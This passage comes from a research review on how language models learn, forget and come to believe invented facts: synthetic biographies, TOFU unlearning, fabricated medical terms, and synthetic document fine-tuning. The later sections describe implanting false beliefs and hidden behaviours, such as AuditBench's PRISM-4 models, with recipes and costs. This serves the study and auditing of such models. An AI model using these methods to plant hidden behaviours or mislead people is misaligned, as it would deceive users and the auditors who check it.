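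The biographies also supported the earlier work on paraphrase. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could complete a biography that had appeared 16 times in training with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the other details, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. Another model of the same size, trained on paraphrased biographies, did better from the name alone, at least for people whose biographies had appeared many times in training.

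### Phases of learning

A model doesn't start learning individual facts right away. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and tested them throughout training with wordings they hadn't seen used for that person. They compared the models' performance with the best guesses possible using only how common each birthplace or employer is.

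The models soon matched the guesser, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to learn about particular people. The length of this plateau grew roughly with the number of people to the power of 0.81, so ten times as many people would make it about six and a half times as long.

During the plateau, the models increasingly drew on the person's name when predicting a detail. Attention is the part of a model that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from scratch with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. They also found that the plateau is shorter if some people appear more often than others, which may partly explain why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

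An experimenter who stopped during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn the facts. The risk is mainly with models trained from scratch, since a pretrained model has presumably already formed the necessary attention patterns.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, took pretrained models, including GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, and trained them further on invented biographies. They searched for "knowledge circuits", small sets of components and connections that reproduce at least 70% of the model's performance on the facts. At first the circuits changed quickly, and importance became concentrated in fewer connections. After a turning point, the layout settled and further improvement came mostly from changes within it. GPT-2 Small reached this point after seven passes through the data, and Phi-1.5 after one.

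To test whether the layout mattered, the researchers took circuit layouts from before and after the turning point and tried both kinds at other stages of training. The later layouts ended up performing 54% better on average. Neither kind improved during the early phase, so the right connections weren't enough by themselves.

### How new facts damage old ones

Training on invented facts can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the original people fell sharply within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this. Even before fine-tuning, the models made confident wrong predictions about people who were not in their training data. These errors began when the models started to learn details about the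 people who were.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined this damage in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained the model on facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, all the questions were about people from that group of 2,000. In other versions, all the questions about one detail, such as the subject of study, were about the 1,000 people left out of the earlier training.

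All the test questions were about people the model had learned about earlier and who did not appear in the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts about one detail cut accuracy on that detail by more than half. It also lowered accuracy on the other details and on real-world questions from the EntityQuestions dataset.

Accuracy depended less on the proportion of new facts than on whether training also included familiar ones. When some of the questions about what people studied involved familiar people, accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added unfamiliar people. Without any familiar people in those questions, even a small number of unfamiliar people caused severe errors.

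After fine-tuning on a reasoning task with unfamiliar people, accuracy on that task was 25.6% lower than after training with familiar people. This loss of accuracy spread to other tasks mainly through similar wording. Accuracy was 16.6% lower on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% lower on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

The two groups disagree about the cause. Dang and colleagues found that their model's attention to people's names fell after it learned new facts, and that this drop was associated with more errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed, and they reproduced the damage in a simple network without attention. They attribute the damage to changes in the feed-forward layers, which seem to store a model's associations.

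Dang and colleagues have some causal evidence, because errors fell when they penalized changes in the output of the attention layers. But on the real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy while attention to the names dropped even further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation. The disagreement might also arise because one group trained small models on biographies while the other fine-tuned a pretrained model on questions.

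Dang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to train the model on unfamiliar people first and end with familiar ones, who made up 20% of the data. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar people, and more accurate than one trained on the same data in random order. An experimenter who plants invented facts by fine-tuning should therefore test some real facts before and after. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy caused by the fine-tuning itself could look like an effect of the particular facts.

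### Facts, exact words and style

A model that can recite a document may still be unable to use its facts, and its score on questions about the document can improve even if it hasn't learned them. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built the *FictionalQA* dataset to separate these cases. GPT-4o wrote outlines of 100 invented events, expanded each into a structured fact sheet, and turned the sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents. The researchers tested their models only on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document.

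They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. They tested exact memory by giving a model the beginning of a document and checking whether it produced the last 50 tokens word for word. They tested knowledge of the facts with multiple-choice questions.

The models learned least from the fact sheets, even though they memorized the sheets almost perfectly. The biography experiments would lead us to expect this. But the researchers trained on only about 66 fact sheets, far fewer than the number of documents, so the models saw each sheet many more times than each document. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of having less variety.

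As a control, Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept a third of the events out of training and asked about those too. Accuracy on the held-out events rose almost as much as on the events in the training data. A good part of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than learning the specific facts, perhaps from learning what kinds of things GPT-4o tends to make up.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent authors for *TOFU*. In their first attempt, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, with a large cluster in 1975, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes", "whispers", "shadows" and "tides". A model could learn to guess such answers for an author it had never read about. The researchers then specified details such as birthplaces, birth dates and genres in advance and took title words from a list of real books, which made the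 invented authors more varied.

### Producing a fact and checking it

Davidson and colleagues trained models on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten different sentences, and found that the models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. This gap wasn't visible in the training loss, which could fall smoothly while the gap opened and closed again. Part of the gap is expected, because answering a yes-or-no question is much easier than producing a full answer, and a model can get half of such questions right by guessing.

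When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the invented answers but could still recognize many of them. This result is harder to explain by guessing. A researcher who asked only open questions would overestimate how much the models had forgotten.

In another test, the researchers changed the facts, for instance by rewriting every training sentence about an invented disease to name a different cure. When asked to name a cure, the models gave the new one. But when asked whether each cure was correct, they said yes to both the new one and the old one. The training text included no statement that the old cure was now wrong. News reports often leave out this kind of information too. An article about a new prime minister, for example, may not mention that the previous one has left office.

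### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain information, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their data. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never trained on that information. For a real person, building that comparison model would mean finding and removing every relevant page and repeating all of pretraining, which is far too expensive.

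Maini and colleagues created 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers each, and fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make this model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining authors only. This "retain model" was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, so it shows how a model would behave after forgetting them completely. Because the authors are invented, producing it takes one extra fine-tuning run.

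The comparison has to allow for what a model can do without any knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers, presumably because many of the answers repeat words from the question. An unlearned model that scores 0.36 may therefore have forgotten everything. Maini and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, which they called the truth ratio:

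truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

They adjusted each probability for answer length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones, even if it no longer produces the true answer. They calculated the ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, in both the unlearned model and the retain model, and compared the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the two distributions. The test's *p*-value is the forgetting score, and a value near 1 means that the test doesn't distinguish the two models.

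None of the four unlearning methods tested worked well. When the task was to forget two invented authors, every *p*-value stayed below 0.05, so the test could still easily detect that the model had trained on them. With 10 or 20 authors, some methods reached high *p*-values, but only by ruining the model. After unlearning, a Llama-2 model asked about one author's literary career started an answer and then repeated the word "running". Forgetting also spread to similar knowledge. In one case, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, fell less on real authors, and hardly changed on general facts about the world.

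TOFU has since become the standard test of unlearning, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). Later methods score much better on it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a *p*-value of 0.99 for the smallest set of authors. That set has only 40 questions, however, so a statistical test can easily miss a real difference. The result also comes from the highest-scoring training epoch, a choice that favours epochs that scored well by chance. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) adds that TOFU does not measure whether unlearning spares the knowledge that is hardest to preserve.

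Facts that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Hubble could help test this, because its biographies were part of the pretraining data, the number of times each one appeared is known, and each model with planted text has a counterpart trained without it.

### Do real facts behave the same way?

Most real facts are connected to other facts. Someone who reads that a person was born in Osaka can guess the person's nationality and first language, and other pages will mention the same person in other contexts. Experimenters usually design invented facts without these connections. In Zucchet and colleagues' biographies, for example, no detail can be worked out from any other, so a correct answer can only come from memory.

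In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a person's place of work, unlike the other details, depended entirely on their employer, so everyone at Meta worked in Menlo Park. The model learned to link the city to the company and not to the person. Given only a person's name, it could hardly ever supply the city, even in some cases where it did well on other details. Such connections are common in real text, so models may store many real facts less directly than they store invented ones.

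Connections to other facts can also make a fact easier to learn. Ou and colleagues found that models consistently learned new facts better when the facts were about entities already in their training data than when the entities were wholly new. Similarly, in Kassner and colleagues' artificial world, BERT memorized facts that fitted a pattern, such as "sparrows can fly" among many facts about birds that fly, more easily than facts that broke one. An experiment with isolated invented facts may therefore underestimate how quickly a model learns typical real ones.

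The effect isn't always large. Wei and colleagues expected their models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from unpopular ones, because other pages discuss popular books more. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. But this was a test of memory for exact text, which may depend less on related knowledge than memory for facts does.

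The best evidence that these findings transfer to real facts comes from studies that repeated an experiment with real material. Dang and colleagues reran their main question-answering experiments with real facts from EntityQuestions and got very similar results. Davidson and colleagues could not control what GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had been trained on, so they used subjects that get different amounts of coverage: stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check answers about the least-covered events. With more coverage they could check answers, and with still more they could also produce them, as with the invented facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

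Coverage is only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, and stock prices differ from lottery numbers in other ways. For example, a stock's price is easy to estimate from the previous day's. The stages seem to occur in the same order for real facts, but the number of exposures each stage takes is probably different. Even among invented facts, that number changed with the size of the corpus, the variety of the wording and the point in training when the facts appeared.

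## Do models treat invented things as real, before and after training?

A model with no information about an invented person can still give that person a birthplace. After further training, it may also start to treat other invented people as real, including some who never appeared in the training text. Either tendency can mislead an experimenter who takes a model's answers about an invented thing as evidence of what it has learned.

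Researchers often say that a model "believes" a claim when it answers as if the claim were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* warns that models have a loose collection of belief-like tendencies, which are harder to check than a well-defined belief, and describes measurement as the core problem in this kind of research. Two reasonable measures of the same belief can therefore disagree.

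### Specific answers about people who don't exist

Someone who is unsure of a fact can say something vaguer. For example, a person who knows only that Allan Peiper was an Australian cyclist can say that he was probably born in Australia, without naming a town. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know.

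The researchers took about 4,500 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, such as Peiper's birth in the state of Victoria, and had a language model replace the subjects with invented ones of a similar background. Peiper's replacements had Australian-sounding names. The researchers tested the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, so they could count how often a name occurred in the training text. They counted names in samples from each of the eight types of fact. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type, and the median invented name at most twice.

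A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could usually distinguish the real names from the invented ones. For models with more than two billion parameters, it scored a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one more than nine times in ten. A second probe could predict, from the activity just before the answer, whether the answer would be specific or general.

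Given the start of a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", the models overwhelmingly continued with a specific place, whether or not the person existed. This could happen just because the first word of the continuation commits a model to a particular name, so Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of ready-made endings. The smaller models gave higher probabilities to correct but vague endings, such as "a region in his country", while the larger ones gave higher probabilities to specific endings that were wrong.

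The first probe may have detected something other than familiarity, because one language model invented all the names and they could share a recognizable style. However, the probe did worst on people's places of birth and death, the group whose invented names appeared most often in the Pile, which suggests that it did detect familiarity. The preference for specific answers is also less surprising given that Pythia models only continue text, and in an encyclopedia a place name nearly always follows "was born in". Still, an experimenter should expect a model to guess when asked about an invented scientist.

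Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, include statements that are neither known to be true nor known to be false because they describe synthetic entities. The paper's probe sorts statements into three categories, where "true" counts as a belief, "false" as a disbelief and "neither" as a suspended belief. A probe with only the first two would have no category for a statement that a model has no grounds to accept or reject.

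They used the probe to measure how well a belief holds up alongside everything else a model hasn't rejected. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. For a believed statement *P*,

stability of *P* = share of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*

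Here *x* stands for all the other statements that the model believes or suspends belief in, and *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among its beliefs. The researchers estimated the conditional probability by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. They also challenged the models' answers in conversation. Among beliefs with the same initial probability, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

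These results concern the stability of beliefs in general, so they don't show how firmly models hold beliefs about invented things. The three-way division is still useful for experiments with invented entities, because a model that fails to reject a claim about an invented drug hasn't necessarily accepted it. A measure with only two outcomes would have to count the model as either accepting or rejecting the claim.

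### Invented medical terms in a prompt

A prompt can present an invented thing as real. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, put one fabricated detail into each of 300 clinical questions. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

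The six models did this in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt. A cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues found no significant improvement from changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The models are now well over a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

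The researchers put these terms only in the prompts, unlike bixonimania, an invented disease that papers online had already discussed. A model that elaborates on "serum neurostatin" may take the test to be real, or it may just go along with a question worded as if it were. The effect of the caution suggests that going along explains much of the result, since the caution adds no information about the test. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026) classifies the experiment as unlike real-world use because the researchers intentionally misrepresented the facts in the prompts.

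Invented terms make answers easy to mark. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any substantial detail in an answer to one of those 45 had to be unsupported, so the researchers didn't need to look up the right answer. They argue that counting hallucinations still isn't enough, because a made-up treatment protocol could do more harm than a made-up citation.

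### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a claim that a model has no reason to accept and surrounds it with thousands of documents in which it is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a version that builds on earlier work by Wang and colleagues. One of their claims is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four main steps:

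1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each type. It writes them, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and leave the tag out of the training loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. They also add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
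4. They fine-tune a chat model to predict the next token in this mixture. They train only an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights that they can store separately and add to the model.

The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Belief in a claim usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Safety researchers use the method to study what a model would do if it held a certain belief or had a hidden habit. The documents often describe invented companies, products or people. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, uses an invented company called Nexus Research and its AI assistant, PRISM-4. News articles, evaluation reports and other documents describe the assistant's behaviour, such as special concern for animals. Because the company is invented, the model has no earlier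 knowledge of it that could conflict with the documents.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3.3-70B model on each of 24 false claims. The claims fell into the same four classes of plausibility that Sutradhar and Roger later used, from events after the model's training cutoff to egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared document training with persuasive prompts and with a method that directly edits particular associations in the weights.

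They tested whether a model applied each claim without being reminded of it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had learned a claim from documents or from a prompt usually applied it, unless the claim was egregious. Models given a claim by direct editing mostly did not apply it.

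To test how firmly models held a claim, the researchers told them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregious, and some tried to persuade the other model. Sutradhar and Roger report that their single model, which accepts claims from a marked part of the prompt, also gave way to repeated objections more readily than models trained on one claim each.

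Probes of the models' internal activity gave more mixed results. Those trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. However, a probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claims, because the probe may be responding to quirks of the synthetic documents, which used words for surprise far more often than web pages do.

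Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional but believable, or missing altogether. All three versions implanted the claims equally well, so attributing a claim to an unfamiliar institution didn't make it harder to implant.

Even when each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious claims. When asked directly, the models could easily recognize from the warning that such a document was false.

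### Training on documents that deny themselves

Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger warnings and named the result Negation Neglect. They made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python. They generated documents that presented each claim as fact, then added several sentences at the start and end saying it was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim.

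| What the model had | Answers that treated the claims as true (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9 |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3 |

The model's answers mostly reflected the warnings when the documents were in its prompt, but not after it was trained on them, even when warnings came before and after every sentence about the claim. Training a smaller model on documents that labelled the claims as fiction, or gave them a 3% probability of being true, raised belief in the claims from 12% to over 97%.

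Putting the denial within the sentence itself worked, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". With documents of this kind, belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. The trained model denied this claim when asked open questions but still tended to fill the gap in a sentence about his job with "dentist". It had apparently learned to associate Holloway with dentistry from the many statements that he wasn't a dentist. Belief dropped to 1.6% when the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training loss.

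Models can sometimes learn from text that something is fictional, as they do with Harry Potter during pretraining. Mayne and colleagues also showed that a model can fit its training documents while denying the claim they make. They achieved this by adding training examples in which the model denied the claim, but belief rose again quickly once they removed those examples and continued training on the documents. Experimenters who plant an invented company in documents labelled as fiction therefore can't rely on the label to keep a model from treating the company as real.

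### Reality drift

The experiments described so far measure a model's belief in the claims it was trained on. Nutter and colleagues also tested how training affected belief in 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up entities that were unrelated to the training documents. Each group was a roughly even mix of people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. The fictional companies included Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*.

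Their main measure is a cloze test, in which the model completes a sentence. One prompt is "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the two possible completions are "real" and "fictional". The belief score is

belief = *p*(real) / (*p*(real) + *p*(fictional))

where each *p* is the probability of that completion, adjusted for its length. The researchers averaged the score over seven wordings of the question and several system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). They then defined

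separation = average belief in real entities − average belief in made-up entities

and did the same for fictional entities. Reality drift is the separation that a model loses in training.

They suspected that the damage came from the usual practice of applying document training to a finished chat model. Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which has only been through pretraining, to follow instructions and hold conversations. Training on 40,000 documents afterwards may interfere with what the model learned in this second stage. Ideally, the document training would come before the second stage, but then researchers would have to repeat that stage every time they changed the documents.

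Grafting is a cheaper approximation. The researchers train the adapter on the base model and then add the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model:

grafted model = chat model + (base model after document training − base model)

The chat model itself never trains on the documents. The table compares this method with ordinary training, averaged over the four AuditBench behaviours. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

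| | Qwen3-14B: original | Ordinary | Grafted | Llama-3.3-70B: original | Ordinary | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the invented targets | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Separation, real − made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Separation, real − fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Consistency of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
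| Trained behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

After ordinary training, Qwen3-14B gave Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter 55%, up from 1%. After grafting, the figures were 18% and 25%. Both methods used the same documents, so the rise depends on which model trains on them as well as on their content.

The last row shows a disadvantage of grafting. On Llama, belief in PRISM-4 was as strong in grafted models as in the others, but they showed the trained behaviour much less, so part of their lower drift might reflect a weaker overall effect. A second experiment, using five false claims from Mayne and colleagues, makes this less likely. Nutter and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Qwen3-14B early, when belief in the claims was about as strong as after grafting (84.2 against 81.8). The separation between real and made-up entities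 was still only 60.3 for this model, compared with 80.5 for the grafted one.

They also ran the full procedure once for comparison, training the base version of Qwen3-14B on documents about one behaviour and then on 200,000 examples of instructions and other tasks. The resulting model's belief in the targets was about 95%, but its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a control model not trained on the documents. So a model can learn that one invented company is real without its belief in others rising much. Grafting didn't fully match this result. In the same experiment, belief in made-up entities was 50% after grafting and 61% after ordinary training.

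Tests at each stage of OLMo-3-32B-Instruct's development also supported the explanation. For the final version, an adapter trained before the chat stage reduced separation from 72.1 to 69.5, while adapters trained at later stages reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), grafting avoided 37% of the drift, though this was a single training run with one behaviour.

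### The document tag and its cost

The AuditBench recipe leaves out the tag that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of every document. They added the tag because models trained without it kept bringing up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. With the tag, a model can learn to produce such text mainly when the tag is present.

Nutter and colleagues found that the tag also removes much of the drift. On Qwen3-14B, it lowered belief in made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7% after ordinary training, and from 23.2% to 9.7% after grafting. Belief in fictional entities fell from 51.7% to 25.7% after ordinary training, and from 29.9% to 16.0% after grafting.

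But the tag also weakened the behaviour that the training was meant to produce, lowering its score by 12.8 points with ordinary training and 9.6 with grafting. When the researchers made the adapters' weight changes 1.5 times as large, grafting regained its advantage over ordinary training, with a separation of 30 to 52 points. The tag may therefore be a good choice for studying factual belief but a poor one for studying behaviour, where an experimenter might need to compare models that show the behaviour equally strongly.

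### Is it really credulity?

The cloze score compares only two completions, and the model may assign both a low probability. For four of the seven wordings on Qwen3-14B, "real" and its alternative together had a median probability below 5%. A score of 53% for Tyrell Corporation therefore doesn't mean that the model would describe the company as real in 53% of conversations.

To check this, the researchers let the models answer freely and had another model judge whether each answer asserted that the entity exists. The two methods gave similar results for which models and groups scored higher (correlation 0.97), but different results for the size of the effect. After ordinary training, Qwen3-14B's belief score for made-up entities was about the same on both measures (60% on the cloze test and 58% in free answers). Its score for fictional entities was 53% on the cloze test but 30% in free answers.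 The cloze test apparently overstated how far the model had come to treat famous fictional entities as real.

Probes of the models' internal activity also showed that ordinary training reduced the separation on Qwen3-14B from 30.0 to 9.7 points, compared with 18.6 after grafting. But here the change came mostly from the real entities, whose score fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. By this measure, the model had become worse at telling real entities from made-up ones, which isn't quite the same as becoming more inclined to believe in made-up ones. "Reality drift" covers both, and an experimenter needs to test real entities as well as made-up ones to tell which has happened.

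### A second control

The usual control in these experiments is the model before training. Suppose a researcher trains a model on documents about PRISM-4, and its belief in PRISM-4 rises from 17% to 94%. The model may have learned what the documents said, but if it now finds every unfamiliar name more believable, some of the rise would have happened for a name that the documents never mentioned.

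Researchers can measure this with made-up entities that are left out of the training. The figures in the table differ slightly from those above because they are Nutter and colleagues' cloze scores for a sample of 125 entities on Qwen3-14B.

| | Belief in targets, before → after (%) | Belief in untrained made-up entities, before → after (%) | Difference between the rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0 → 94.1 | 5.7 → 60.1 | 22.7 |
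| Grafting | 17.0 → 97.3 | 5.7 → 22.8 | 63.2 |

Ordinary training and grafting had nearly identical results on the targets, but they differed on invented entities that the documents didn't mention. Ordinary training raised belief in those entities by 54 points, and grafting raised it by 17.

The content of the documents may account for more of the first rise than the 23 points left after the subtraction, because belief can't go above 100%. If general credulity had already raised belief in a target to 60%, there would be little room left for it to rise, however much the model learned about the target. Still, the comparison shows that a high score for the target is weak evidence by itself. The starting scores matter too, since Llama-3.3-70B gave the targets a 38.5% chance of being real before any training, perhaps because "Nexus Research" sounds like a real firm.

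The same problem can affect other conclusions. If a model trained to lie about one subject begins to lie about others, dishonesty may have spread, or the training may have damaged the model's grasp of what is true. Held-out facts serve as the same kind of control in the fact-injection studies.

### Removing the items that the model misjudged

Nutter and colleagues chose their entities partly by how the original models scored them. They kept a real entity only if its average score for being real was above 50%, and a fictional or made-up one only if its average was below 50%. They rejected 5 of 156 candidates, all because of Llama-3.3-70B's scores. Four were made-up names that scored above 50%, and the fifth was a fictional entity that scored about 50%. They also tried 15 wordings of the question and kept the seven that separated real entities from the others by more than 50 points in both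 models.

If a model already treats a made-up company as real before training, that company is little use for testing whether training makes the model more credulous. Likewise, a wording that fails to separate Marie Curie from an invented person before training is no use for measuring a loss of separation afterwards. One of the rejected wordings, "In truth, {name} is", had a separation of zero.

Choosing items and wordings that gave good scores before training makes the original models look better at recognizing invented things than they are, so some decline on a later test would be unsurprising. This can't explain the difference between grafting and ordinary training, because both used the same items. The removed names also can't have had much effect on the size of the drift. They were 4 of Llama's 51 invented candidates, so including them could have lowered its original separation by at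 most 8 points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 55. On Qwen3-14B all the candidates passed, so only the choice of wordings could have mattered.

Llama treated about one in twelve of the made-up candidate names as real without any training on synthetic documents. A measure of how often an unmodified model treats invented things as real should include these rejected names, even if they are unsuitable for measuring what training changes.

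## How are invented names made, and are they neutral?

An invented name can suggest a woman, a drug or a Dutch town even if it appears in no model's training data. These associations depend partly on how the researcher made the name.

### Five ways to make a name

The simplest method is to join syllables. Matelsky and colleagues used between two and five for each word, as in "klarbu".

A Markov chain imitates real words more closely. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used one to write statements that are neither true nor false, such as that the city of Staakess is in Soldovadago. The program cuts real names into overlapping fragments, so that "ability" becomes *ab*, *bi*, *il*, *li*, *it* and *ty*, plus markers for the start and end. It then counts which fragments follow which:

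probability that *j* follows *i* = times *j* follows *i* / times any fragment follows *i*

It makes a new name by starting at the start marker and drawing one fragment after another with these probabilities. The study used two-letter fragments for countries and three-letter ones for most other things. Longer fragments keep more of the original names, so the results sound more natural but are more likely to be real names.

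A third method alters a real word, as Pantelidou and colleagues did with "rospital". Wuggy also starts from a real word but swaps parts of its syllables.

Researchers can name invented people by recombining real names. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) took the 50,000 most common first names and surnames in the United States, picked 100 of each at random and paired them. Random pairing can produce unlikely combinations, because certain first names tend to go with certain surnames. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a more careful method, which builds whole synthetic people from census tables and name frequencies.

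The last method is to ask a language model for names. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) prompted GPT-4 to act as a "fake named entity generator" for 18 types of thing, from people to laws. Gu and colleagues also told their model not to refer to anything that already exists.

The table shows one name from each method. "Denise Okafor" is an illustration, and the token splits are guesses because tokenizers split names differently.

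| Method | Name | Possible tokens | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined syllables | klarbu | klar + bu | German, where *klar* means "clear" |
| Markov chain | Staakess | Sta + ak + ess | Dutch, from the double *a*; perhaps female, from *-ess* |
| Altered word | rospital | ros + pital | A hospital |
| Recombined names | Denise Okafor | Denise + Ok + afor | A middle-aged woman with a Nigerian surname |
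| Language model | Cycle Ridge | Cycle + Ridge | A place in an English-speaking country, with bicycles |

Even the random syllables produced a German word. "Soldovadago" contains most of "Moldova" and ends like "Tobago", so a model could easily guess that it names a country.

An invented name can reveal facts about an entity as well as its type. In Gu and colleagues' data, "Cycle Ridge" is a city designed for bicycle traffic, so a model could answer a question about its transport without having read about it. Real names can contain clues too, as "University of Toronto" does about the university's location. Without any such clues, a renamed world would be harder than the original, and part of the knowledge advantage gap would come from their absence. But in an experiment on whether a model has learned a planted fact, the name shouldn't reveal that fact.

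### What first names bring with them

Recombined names look ordinary, but each half has appeared in the model's training data and can bring associations with it. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, showed how strongly a first name can evoke one famous person. After the word "Donald", the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a 71% probability of being the next word. The probability rose to 99% after the start of a sentence about a CNN report, and was still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

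The association also affected answers. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short reading questions about two people and swapped the two names. Five models fine-tuned on a standard question-answering dataset changed their answers in 7 to 16% of cases. Two models fine-tuned on a different task, whose examples include many names that don't refer to anyone in particular, changed theirs in at most 2.5%. So the right training can remove much of the effect. These models are old, and the experiments used first names alone, so the results don't show how strongly models associate an invented full name like "Donald Okafor" with Donald Trump.

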